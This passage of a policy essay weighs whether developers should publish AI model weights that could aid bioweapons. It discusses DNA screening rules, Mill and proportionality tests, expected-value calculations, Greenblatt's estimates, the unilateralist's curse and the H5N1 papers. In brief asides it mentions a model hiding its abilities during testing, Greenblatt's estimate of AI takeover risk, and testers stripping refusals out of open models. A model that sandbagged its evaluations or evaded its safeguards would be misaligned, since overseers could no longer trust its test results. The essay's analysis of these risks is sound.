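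Many suppliers already screen orders voluntarily. Gammack, an industry executive, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier that skips the checks saves money and may win the order. He also warns that screening has to improve, because most systems look for resemblance to known threats and AI can produce designs that look less like anything in nature. AI models may therefore weaken the screening that is supposed to offset the risk of releasing them.

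On November 5, 2026 the White House issued a stronger DNA screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious requests and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test whether suppliers meet them. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

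The policy does not take full effect until October 2027, and it does not cover private companies or individuals who buy DNA with their own money. These buyers matter most when the threat is a lone attacker. A supplier that serves both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but it does not have to.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting in *Science*, quotes three biologists who welcomed the policy or accepted the need for screening but saw gaps. Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but was unsure that NIST would get the money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt, who worked on the 2023 Llama 2 study, thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of the wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that it applies only in the United States, does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories,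 and leaves open other ways of producing a dangerous pathogen.

Congress could extend screening to all buyers. A Senate bill introduced in January would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require every supplier to screen its orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). NTI wants Congress to combine it with a related bill before the House and pass the result early in 2027. Binding rules would follow within a year, so even on NTI's preferred schedule they might not arrive until 2028.

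Other governments are not much further along. *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, in The Straits Times, reports that Britain has issued only guidance so far, though ministers are considering a law. The European Union's proposed Biotech Act includes new biosecurity safeguards, but according to Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap*, the European Parliament and member governments had not yet begun formal scrutiny of it. A customer refused in one country could also try another, and according to ChinaTalk, China has about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) is more hopeful that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep selling to American customers.

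### Other controls outside the model

Controls on fissile material already provide most of the protection against nuclear weapons, so nuclear risk alone is little reason to withhold a general-purpose model. Controls on chemical weapon ingredients are less complete because many have ordinary industrial uses, but they can still make it hard to buy enough to kill thousands of people.

Governments can also restrict risky biological research. In July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful in specified ways and have serious consequences for society. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* notes that institutions must now check all their life-science projects for such risks, not just those that already look dangerous.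 These checks could catch a worrying project regardless of how much an AI model contributed to it, if the institution takes federal money.

Vaccines, hospital capacity and disease surveillance limit the damage if everything else fails. Gronvall wants governments to spend more on them because they help whether an epidemic is natural or deliberate. Britain has started to strengthen these defences. In July, the Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) announced a new approach to biological surveillance. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million, from the government and companies, for using AI to strengthen the country's resistance to biological threats. These measures don't restrict software users. But surveillance detects an outbreak only after people are infected, and Amodei's view that biological defence takes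 years even in the best case seems right for most new pathogens.

### Whether physical controls arrive in time

Physical controls are slow to build. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American DNA screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. A mandatory policy that covers only some buyers has therefore taken 24 years. The people working on the problem don't expect to finish soon either. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists the funder Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030, which include getting more than 80% of suppliers to screen their orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the first goal were only just met, nearly a fifth of suppliers could still be doing no screening, so Sentinel Bio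 also wants to keep attackers from knowing which suppliers might let an order through.

AI advances much faster than this. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly four to eight months in general ability. If that continues, people will be able to download models as capable as today's best closed ones before the American policy takes full effect in October 2027.

Even good physical controls would not make a release harmless. Suppose releasing a model would double the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1% to 2%, and screening would stop half of all such attacks. The chance would then be 1% with both the release and screening, the same as with neither, but 0.5% with screening alone. Someone who wants to withhold the weights can therefore support screening and still object to the release. A defender of openness can answer that screening halves the harm the release does,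 from one percentage point to half a point, without reducing its benefits. Both are correct, and screening is worth having whether or not the weights are released.

### Which models have a milder option today

A milder measure is most likely to suffice for a general-purpose language model that its developer has not yet trained. The developer can filter hazardous biology out of the training data for a small fraction of the training cost, test whether skilled people can restore that knowledge, and publish the weights with all four freedoms intact. For small and medium-sized models, the evidence that this works is good enough to make it normal practice now. For a model the size of K3, the approach is promising but unproven, and the developer should be ready to keep the weights private if the tests show that the knowledge can be restored.

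A developer whose model has already learned dangerous biological knowledge has fewer options. Methods for moving that knowledge into a removable part of the model are still experimental, and refusal training is too easy to undo. For now, the developer can host the model with safeguards or give vetted researchers access, but has no proven way to publish the weights safely.

For models whose main danger is hacking, filtering helps somewhat, and a staged release gives defenders time to prepare. Developers can publish a weak specialised biological design tool if they leave out the riskiest training data, as Evo 2's developers did. Vetted access is better suited to a tool strong enough to help make a human virus more dangerous, because relatively few people need such a tool and most of them already work in institutions that can vouch for them.

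## How to weigh the harm against freedom and revenue

When no milder measure is good enough, somebody has to choose between a restriction that takes a useful model away from everyone and a release that might help one person kill many others. Some people ask whose rights each option would violate. Judges in many countries use a proportionality test, which checks whether a restriction's benefits justify the loss of liberty. Economists and many AI researchers compare expected values, multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. Philosophers disagree in much the same way about why free speech deserves protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, some treat it as a natural right, some as a limit on how a state may justify its laws, and others as a rule that makes people better off.

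### Mill and the sale of poisons

The British philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) for the harm principle, which holds that people answer to society only for conduct that affects others. The principle permits interference to prevent harm, but Mill denied that harm always justifies interference. For example, anyone who wins a job disappoints the other applicants, but society is better off allowing people to compete for jobs.

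Publishing weights affects strangers, so the harm principle leaves governments free to regulate it. Mill's remarks on poisons are a better guide to whether they should. People buy poison for useful purposes as well as for murder, and a restriction affects both kinds of buyer. He warned that governments can abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because almost any freedom makes some crime easier. He therefore opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase. He accepted warning labels, and he wanted sellers to record each buyer's name and address, the quantity sold and the stated purpose. These records would make it much harder for a poisoner to escape detection, with little inconvenience to honest buyers.

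Mill's register would suit a hosted model, whose provider can keep such records, and it resembles the new American rules for DNA suppliers. It would do little for open weights, because even if a website recorded the name of everyone who downloaded a model, any of them could pass on a copy without keeping a record. The register also works by making it likely that the police will catch a murderer afterwards, which would do little to prevent an epidemic. Mill would have prohibited poisons outright only if nobody had a lawful use for them, but he did not consider a product with millions of lawful users that could also help one person kill a million others.

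### Answering for another person's crime

A developer can object that the blame belongs to the terrorist who chose to kill. In 1972 the philosopher Thomas Scanlon argued that a government may not restrict speech on the ground that it persuaded someone that a crime was worth committing, since citizens must be free to judge such arguments for themselves. He did not extend this protection to speech that gives people the means to do what they already wanted to do, such as instructions for making nerve gas. A model that helps someone build a weapon supplies such means, so even this strong defence of free speech would let a government weigh the value of open release against the danger.

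The line between reasons and means is not always clear. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Scanlon's “A Theory of Freedom of Expression”* give the example of telling a robber that a certain bank has poor security, which is both a reason to choose that bank and a means of robbing it. This ambiguity matters less for weapons, because a person who asks a model how to start an epidemic has presumably already decided it is worth doing.

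In American criminal law, a speaker's guilt can depend on what they knew or intended. A federal statute forbids teaching someone to make an explosive or a weapon of mass destruction while knowing that the person intends to use the lesson for a violent federal crime. Christopher Arthur, who received a 25-year sentence under the statute, argued on appeal that it covers too much protected speech. Judge Agee, writing for the appeals court, called this a new question for the court, and the judges ruled against Arthur two to one. The majority reasoned that knowingly helping a criminal in this way is part of the crime, even if the teacher does not want it to happen (quoted in Reason, 2025).

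A developer who posts weights publicly knows at most that some unidentified user may be dangerous, so this law would rarely apply. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, the law professor Eugene Volokh examined whether courts should also consider how severe the harm is. In a draft quoted by a commenter on Schneier on Security (2005), he proposed protecting most such speech, with an exception for harm on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague.

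That exception also seems ethically right. A pharmacist who sold a deadly poison to a million strangers would know that some of them were probably dangerous, without knowing which. A buyer who used it to kill someone would be more to blame, but the pharmacist would still be responsible too. The same is true of a developer who publishes a model despite good evidence that it could help cause an epidemic.

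### People who never agreed to the risk

Most of the people an epidemic would kill have no say in whether a company publishes a model. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, calls publishing a model that has a reasonable chance of significantly helping amateurs make biological weapons "a unilateral and aggressive action", unless an impartial and legitimate third party made the decision. He says this even though he thinks such a release might do more good than harm.

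Nobody could get the consent of eight billion people, and a rule that required it would also forbid cars and most medical research. People usually accept that others may expose them to a small risk if they benefit from the same activity and someone will compensate them if it goes wrong. Driving roughly meets this standard, because most people travel by road and drivers carry insurance. Open release of a dangerous model meets it much less well, because some of the people at risk never use AI and no company could compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic. The lack of consent therefore doesn't rule out release, but it is a reason to demand more public benefit than a purely voluntary risk would need.

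Users also have a claim, because a restriction takes something from millions of people who have done nothing wrong on the grounds that a stranger might commit a crime. Rights explain why both sides have a serious complaint, but they give little guidance when the chance of harm could be one in a thousand or one in a million and nobody knows which.

### The proportionality test

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries ask four questions about a law that limits a right. Suppose a government forbids developers to publish the weights of any model that outside testers find would seriously help someone make a biological weapon. The test would apply as follows:

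1. Does the law have a legitimate aim? Preventing mass death clearly qualifies. Protecting domestic companies from Chinese competition would not justify this law, even if officials described it as a weapons measure.
2. Is the law suitable, meaning that it would help achieve the aim? It need not work perfectly. It would fail if people could already download an equally dangerous model, or if foreign developers were certain to publish one next week.
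3. Is it necessary? The government must show that no milder measure would work about as well. If a developer could filter the hazardous material out of the training data and keep the rest of the model open, a complete ban would go too far.
4. Is the benefit worth the cost to liberty? A six-month delay costs much less than a permanent ban, so a smaller danger can justify it.

The order of the four questions is useful because a pointless or excessive law fails before anyone has to put a value on freedom. The American test of intermediate scrutiny partly overlaps with them. Constitutional rights generally bind governments, not companies, but a company could also ask itself these questions before deciding to withhold a model.

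Tse and colleagues use a similar idea to sort models into three zones. Developers would publish the weights of a model in the green zone. In the yellow zone they would use staged release, vetted access or a hosted service, and in the red zone they would suspend the release. Tse and colleagues note that the question is much more often which form of release is appropriate than whether to release anything at all.

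The fourth question is the test's weak point, because two judges could agree about how dangerous a model is and how valuable openness is, yet disagree about which matters more. The test also puts the burden of proof on the government, so when the science is uncertain, the result depends on how much evidence the court demands.

### A break-even calculation

Expected value provides a common scale. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that publishing a model's weights is worth $5 billion a year to the public, and that the only danger is a catastrophe that would kill a million people. If society values each life at $10 million, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The release breaks even when:

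Added risk per year × $10 trillion = $5 billion

The expected harm of the release exceeds its benefit if the model adds more than a 0.0005 (1 in 2,000) risk a year. At that threshold, the release would cause 500 expected deaths a year.

The break-even risk depends heavily on the inputs. If existing open models already provide nine-tenths of the benefit, the release is worth only $500 million and breaks even at a risk of 1 in 20,000. If the catastrophe would kill 10,000 people instead of a million, the release is worthwhile up to a risk of 1 in 20.

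Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, modelled attacks by individuals and very small groups who engineer a virus to cause an epidemic. He estimated how many people could make a virus, how many of these would try, how many would escape detection, and how often an attack would cause an epidemic. If AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science or engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan the attack, he estimated that the chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1% a year without new safeguards. That means about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which Righetti values at roughly $100 billion.

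This increase is about 17 times the break-even risk in the invented example. However, Righetti estimates the risk if AI reached a certain ability, not the risk from any existing model. The laboratory trial of beginners found no such effect from mid-2025 models, although it was too small to rule one out completely. Righetti's estimate is also very uncertain, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13% for the yearly chance with AI. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed Righetti's model, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, again with wide ranges.

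### The value of waiting for a test

The break-even calculation treats the added risk as known, but a developer usually has to decide without knowing it. Suppose there is a chance q that the invented model is dangerous, in which case releasing it adds 1% a year to the chance of the catastrophe. Otherwise it adds nothing. A perfect test would reveal which is true, but it takes six months. Over ten years, in billions of dollars and ignoring interest:

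Release now = 50 − 1,000q

Test first = 47.5(1 − q)

The 50 is $50 billion in benefits, or $5 billion a year for ten years. A dangerous model costs 1% of $10 trillion each year, or $1,000 billion over the decade. Testing first gives up six months of benefits, which leaves $47.5 billion. The public receives this only if the model turns out to be safe, because the developer never publishes a dangerous one.

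| Chance that the model is dangerous (q) | Release now | Test first | Never release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.0 | 47.5 | 0 |
| 1% | 40.0 | 47.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 45.1 | 0 |
| 10% | −50.0 | 42.8 | 0 |

Testing first is the best choice once q, the chance of danger, exceeds about 0.26%, or 1 in 380. If no test were available, never releasing would be better than releasing now only if q were above 5%. A 1% chance of danger therefore justifies a six-month delay for testing, but not a permanent ban.

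This suggests that the amount of evidence a government needs should depend on what it wants to do. NTIA's demand for significant evidence of risk seems reasonable for a permanent restriction but too strict for a short delay.

### Poor tests and rival models

Unlike the perfect test, a real one may miss dangerous models or raise a false alarm that keeps a harmless model private. The next table shows how much each problem raises the level of q at which waiting becomes worthwhile, with the other invented figures unchanged.

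| Situation | Waiting wins once q exceeds |
|---|---|
| The test is perfect | 0.26% |
| It misses half of dangerous models | 0.50% |
| It wrongly blocks one harmless model in ten | 0.76% |
| It makes both kinds of mistake | 1.4% |
| The test is perfect, but a rival will publish an equal model in six months | 5% |

False alarms do more damage here than missed dangers. When q is small, nearly every model is harmless, so wrongly blocking a tenth of them loses nearly a tenth of the total benefit. Developers' fear of an overcautious regulator is therefore reasonable, even on their opponents' assumptions. If a test took two years instead of six months, the loss from waiting would also be four times as large.

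A rival changes the calculation even more. If another company is certain to publish an equal model when the test ends, waiting only postpones the danger and the benefits by six months, so the developer should release now unless q is above 5%. But if a rule made the rival take the same test, that threshold would fall back to 0.26%.

If people can already download an equal model, q is close to zero and there is no reason to wait, even if the release would do little more than lower prices.

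### Greenblatt's analysis

Greenblatt applied this kind of reasoning in June 2025, soon after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons. He estimated that if developers published the weights of models that had clearly reached that level, there would be about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability.

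Greenblatt attributes most of those deaths to a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He puts the increase at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. An increase of 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his full estimate depends on a higher probability or on worse outcomes, such as early attacks inspiring imitators. At $1 million to $10 million a life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubts that the ordinary benefits of open release are that large, since they would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1%.

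Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of open weights probably outweigh the harm, because he is more worried about humans losing control of much more powerful AI. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20% of people on average. Open weights let researchers outside the large companies retrain models and study their inner workings, and may make the public more aware of what AI can do. He expects this to reduce the danger from more powerful AI enough to outweigh the deaths from misuse.

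He does not campaign for such releases, which he calls "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, but he thinks people who share his main worry should not campaign against them either. His view would change if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, since that would remove much of the benefit of open ones. He expects open release to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without help, or accelerate the development of new biological weapons. Models have advanced a good deal since he wrote, so his argument gives less support to publishing the strongest ones today.

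When OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, Greenblatt estimated that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths in expectation. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, he gave about a 25% chance that the model would in retrospect meet OpenAI's High threshold. He tentatively supported the release but was reluctant to endorse it because of the deaths it might cause. He also said that Redwood would probably find the model useful for its own research, so he had an interest in its release.

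### What his critics say

The strongest objection to Greenblatt's conclusion is that developers could withhold their most capable models with little loss to safety research. A reader who replied to *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* had found little evidence that safety researchers used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models. According to the reader, they mostly used much smaller ones, which become dangerous later and are cheaper to filter. Greenblatt replied that researchers did use some fairly large models and would use larger ones over time, but he agreed that the value was quite uncertain.

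Other readers questioned the number of deaths. One pointed out that terrorists already have many cheap ways to cause great damage and hardly ever use them. Greenblatt accepted that potential bioterrorists are few, but answered that his low probabilities require only a handful of moderately competent attempts. Vasco Grilo compared the estimate with past epidemics, which killed an average of about 0.029% of the world's population each year from 1900 to 2023. That rate would mean about 2.4 million deaths a year now. Greenblatt's 100,000 would raise this by about 4%, and Grilo did not know whether that was too much or too little. Righetti's figure of 12,000 is much lower, but it covers only attacks by individuals and very small groups.

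Some critics thought release was more dangerous than Greenblatt allowed. One suggested that a surge of bioterrorism might make governments worse at handling AI at a critical time. Another feared that a dangerous model could hide its abilities during testing and that a company would then release it. On the other side, a sceptic called much AI safety work self-serving because companies with closed models benefit from the belief that open ones are deadly. The sceptic also compared restrictions on weights to earlier attempts to ban encryption.

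Most of the replies about gpt-oss discussed its ability. One reader thought it was so unreliable that it posed almost no risk, and another, who had laboratory experience, doubted that written tests could measure the practical skills an attacker needs.

### Small probabilities of enormous harm

Greenblatt's conclusion depends on comparing a large number of deaths with a far larger one. If 20% of the world's 8.2 billion people die in expectation, that is about 1.6 billion deaths. A release that kills 100,000 people in a year would save as many lives as it takes if it cut that toll by about one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small. By the same arithmetic, the release would be unjustified if it made an AI takeover slightly more likely, for instance by helping more companies build dangerous systems, which Greenblatt acknowledges is possible.

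If someone claims that an outcome is bad enough, even a tiny probability of it can outweigh everything else. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Regulators could ignore any probability below a fixed limit, such as one in a million, but a thousand releases that each fall just below the limit could together add a risk of almost one in a thousand. It is better to give little weight to a probability that nobody can support with evidence, and to be especially careful when a small change in the probability would reverse the conclusion.

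This caution applies less to biological attacks than to human extinction. Righetti's estimates of 0.15% and 1% a year, which draw on past attacks, interviews and forecasts, are not tiny. Governments routinely prepare for disasters with a 1% yearly chance, such as severe floods. The estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but that is a reason to test the models and collect better evidence, not to treat the risk as zero.

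### Why freedom counts for more than revenue

The invented $5 billion combined several kinds of benefit that deserve different weights. In discussing poisons, Mill thought that restricting the sale of a product might wrong the buyer, who loses the use of it, but not the seller. He regarded trade as a social activity that governments may regulate, and defended free trade mainly because it gives people good and cheap products. By this reasoning, a hospital that can no longer run a model on its own computers, or a scientist who can no longer study one, has a stronger complaint than a company that earns less.

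There are other reasons to rank software freedom above revenue. A government could compensate a developer for six months of lost sales, but money is a poor substitute for being able to examine a system that affects your life. Outside researchers who study a model also protect other people by finding faults that the developer missed or did not report. And when a company loses customers to a competitor, much of the lost revenue goes to the competitor, so that part is not a loss to the public.

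Revenue still matters because it pays for open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI told NTIA that many companies had invested heavily in publishing weights, for various reasons. If a rule made open release unprofitable, companies might stop publishing harmless models too, and users would lose the freedom those models gave them. It is reasonable to count lost revenue to the extent that it would reduce future open releases. Closed companies' profits from a ban should not count in its favour.

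Mill also thought that alcohol sellers' interest in encouraging drunkenness justified the state in requiring guarantees from them, but not in closing them down, because other customers needed them. Requiring a company that profits from releasing a model to have it tested first would fit this view well.

### Who gains and who loses

An expected-value total does not show how the gains and losses are distributed. Suppose 500 million people share the $5 billion, so that each gains $10 a year. At the break-even risk, the release also causes 500 expected deaths a year. These are equal in the calculation, but many people would refuse to let 500 others die so that they could each have $10. Societies do accept comparable trades on the roads, where slower traffic would save lives but delay each driver slightly. However, road crashes seldom kill anyone far from the road, while an epidemic could kill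 people in countries where hardly anybody used the model.

Poor countries could lose a lot whether model weights are released or withheld. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that communities in low-resource regions risk being excluded from AI's benefits without open weights. Those regions often have fewer hospital beds and wait longer for vaccines, so an epidemic might hurt them most. It would be unfair to value people's lives less because they earn less, which is a good reason to use the same value per life for everybody.

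### Conditions for overriding openness

These ways of weighing agree on more than their supporters usually suggest. Taken together, they point to six conditions that a restriction on publishing weights should meet:

1. **Severity.** The danger is mass death. Anterola and colleagues note that laws in California and New York define a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The financial limit alone would include many cyberattacks that kill nobody, so it is too low for this purpose.
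2. **Credible uplift.** Skilled testers have retrained the model without its refusals and found that it would materially improve a realistic attacker's chance of success. A reasonable suspicion should be enough for a short delay.
3. **A real difference from what is public.** The model offers more dangerous help than people can already get from models they can download.
4. **No adequate milder measure.** Data filtering, vetted access or DNA screening would not reduce the danger to an acceptable level.
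5. **A restriction that would work.** Withholding the weights would keep the ability from attackers for long enough to matter, despite rivals, foreign developers and theft.
6. **Review.** The restriction expires on a fixed date unless fresh evidence supports it. Tse and colleagues point out that the same model can be too dangerous for one society and acceptable for another with better defences. Improved screening or vaccines could therefore make it safe to publish weights that a developer had withheld.

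Strict defenders of software freedom, such as Stallman, reject the first condition as a reason to limit what users may do, so the others hardly matter to them. People who rely on free-speech law can accept all six conditions in principle, but they would probably challenge a restriction under the fourth and fifth, where the government's evidence is often weakest.

Advocates of a marginal-risk test accept all the conditions on the list, and the third is their main demand. They disagree about how much proof the second requires. NTIA asked for evidence of risk, while the July 2026 industry letter called for demonstrated harm.

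Advocates of a capability threshold would not require the third condition in every case, because small additions to the risk accumulate. They would also reverse the burden of proof in the second condition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) comes close to treating the first two conditions as sufficient. It recommends careful cost-benefit analysis for open models in general, but calls it irresponsible to release the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction.

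Greenblatt's argument shows that a model could meet all six conditions and still be worth publishing if it greatly helped vaccine research or made later AI safer. Anyone who wants to publish on those grounds should have to show that researchers could not get most of the benefit through vetted access, which would expose the public to much less risk.

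## Who should decide

When any developer can publish a model's weights, the least cautious one decides for everybody. This can go badly even if every developer means well and judges carefully, because the chance that somebody makes a mistake grows with the number of developers deciding.

### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) examines situations in which each of several people can take a step that affects everyone. It assumes that they all want only the common good, but that any of them may misjudge what the step would do. Whoever most overestimates its value will go ahead, even if the others can see that it would do harm. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

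An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), gives a formula. If each of N developers has a probability p of wrongly judging a dangerous release to be safe, then:

P(at least one publishes) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If ten developers independently decide whether to release a dangerous ability, and each is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that at least one makes it public is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The chance is 27% with three developers and 88% with twenty.

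The formula assumes that all the developers have an equally dangerous model and that they make their mistakes independently. In practice they might all rely on the same flawed test and so be right or wrong together, which would bring the chance closer to 10%. The formula also leaves out developers' commercial reasons to publish or withhold. The 65% is better read as an illustration of how quickly small chances of error add up than as a forecast.

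Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could share their evidence before anyone acts. They could also require a larger expected benefit when many others face the same choice. In one version of the model, four people deciding separately should each act only if the benefit they expect is at least as large as the typical error in their estimates. Developers could instead vote and accept the result. If ten developers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, the chance that six or more are wrong about the same release is about 1 in 6,800.

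Scientists have cooperated like this before. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They settled on guidelines at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. But they belonged to one profession in one country, and most had little money at stake.

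A vote among AI developers would also leave out most of the people at risk. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it would exclude people who could have developed the ability but chose not to because of the danger. The voters would be mostly people who had already judged the work worth doing.

### The mistakes a gatekeeper makes

Suppose a single gatekeeper replaces the ten developers and is no better at judging than they were. The chance that a dangerous model is released falls from 65% to 10%. But if the gatekeeper also wrongly blocks one safe model in ten, the public never gets that model, whereas at least one of ten separate developers would almost certainly have published it.

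Giving more agencies a veto can increase the number of safe releases that are wrongly blocked. If ten agencies each had a veto, and each independently objected to 10% of safe releases, together they would block about 65% of them. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this reversed form of the unilateralist's curse with the Norse myth of Baldr, a god who could have returned from the dead if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused.

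Gatekeepers may also be less neutral than the arithmetic assumes. Officials may block too many models, because the public will blame them for approving one that helps cause an epidemic, but hardly anyone will notice if blocking a safe model keeps researchers from discovering new medicines. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign rivals may instead approve too many.

A broader objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so hostile to independent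 thought that a bias towards acting alone did some good. The objection seems weaker for weapons, because a society can learn from many failed experiments but might not recover from a single engineered epidemic.

National gatekeepers do not remove the curse, because the country with the most favorable view of a release is the most likely to allow it. If the United States and China each had a gatekeeper that independently approved 10% of dangerous models by mistake, and approval by either was enough, a dangerous model would have a 19% chance of being released. That is much lower than 65%, but nearly twice the chance with one gatekeeper for the whole world.

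### The bird-flu papers

Biologists faced a similar decision in 2011. The Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier reported that his team had altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for flu in people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people who had caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in the United States had done similar work, and the two teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

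The American government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, what the journals should do. In December 2011, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously that the journals should leave out the information needed to repeat the experiments. Vetted experts would still get the full data. In January the researchers agreed to pause this kind of work for 60 days, and they later extended the pause to about a year.

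The board reversed itself in March 2012. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the members unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data and methods in Fouchier's after some further changes. The authors had supplied new data, and the majority now thought that the altered viruses were not both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority concluded that Fouchier's manuscript would directly help someone misuse the research.

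New data were only part of the reason. *One Study, Two Paths* quotes board member Ken Berns as saying that there was no good international way to send the missing details to the people who needed them and that "no agency was willing to take it on". By the March meeting, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*, officials had effectively ruled out the compromise, so the members could recommend only full publication or none.

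One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, accused officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) of planning a one-sided meeting. CIDRAP News, which Osterholm publishes, describes his leaked letter in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He complained that the experts who explained how easily others could repeat the work did the same kind of research, and that the board heard from nobody who tracked H5N1 in the field. He also called the secret security briefing nearly useless. In CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*, an NIH official replied that the agenda was not designed to produce a particular outcome. Either way, the NIH had a conflict of interest because it had helped pay for the research.

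**The Dutch licence.** The board could only advise, but the Dutch government told Fouchier that he legally needed an export licence to send his paper to an American journal. Publishing without one could have meant up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Fouchier applied under protest and got the licence. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, then sued to contest the requirement on principle.

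The case settled very little. European export rules exempt basic research, so a court had to decide whether this work was basic or applied. A district court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015, finding that the centre had no case because it had already received the licence. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch expert on research ethics, told Arms Control Law that the common view was that scientists still needed a licence, and that anyone challenging the rule should sue before applying for one.

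### What expert boards need

The bird-flu case shows that knowing the science isn't enough. The board's members understood influenza very well but still split 12 to 6 over what one paper would allow a reader to do. AI evaluators have to predict what people will do with a model that can answer millions of questions, so they will probably disagree at least as much.

Boards also need to act early. Fouchier had announced his results before the NSABB saw the paper, and the board concluded that officials should identify such problems near the start of a project. For an AI model, this could mean agreeing on tests before training begins. The developer could then still filter the training data, and nobody could choose the tests to suit the result.

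The compromise failed because nobody had built the system it depended on. A board that recommends giving a model's weights only to vetted laboratories will have the same trouble unless an agency already checks applicants and guards the weights.

Whoever chooses the questions and witnesses can influence the answer. The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences proposed a permanent commission that scientists could consult throughout their research. The Dutch government rejected the proposal in 2014, saying that its own export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent.

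American officials tried to separate the people who reviewed research from those who paid for it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes a 2013 rule that sent certain bird-flu proposals to reviewers above the funding agency. But that rule and its successors up to 2024 covered only government-funded research. A similar rule for AI would miss nearly all the models in this dispute, since private companies pay for them.

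### Five possible deciders

No existing institution has all the knowledge, independence, legitimacy and reach needed to make this decision. An institution has legitimacy if the people affected have reason to accept its right to decide, and reach if it can make its decision effective.

| Who decides | Knowledge | Independence | Legitimacy | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know the model best, but may know little about weapons | Low, since they profit from selling or publishing | Low, since strangers bear the risk | Their own models, until they publish the weights |
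| Hosting platforms | Do little testing for weapons | Mixed, since they need models to attract users | Low | Most casual downloads, but not private copies |
| National governments | Have secret intelligence, and sometimes skilled testers | Separate from companies, but have political and military aims | High if courts and legislatures can check them | Their own territory |
| Independent evaluators | Often high | Depends on who pays and who grants access | Low without a public mandate | None without someone to enforce their findings |
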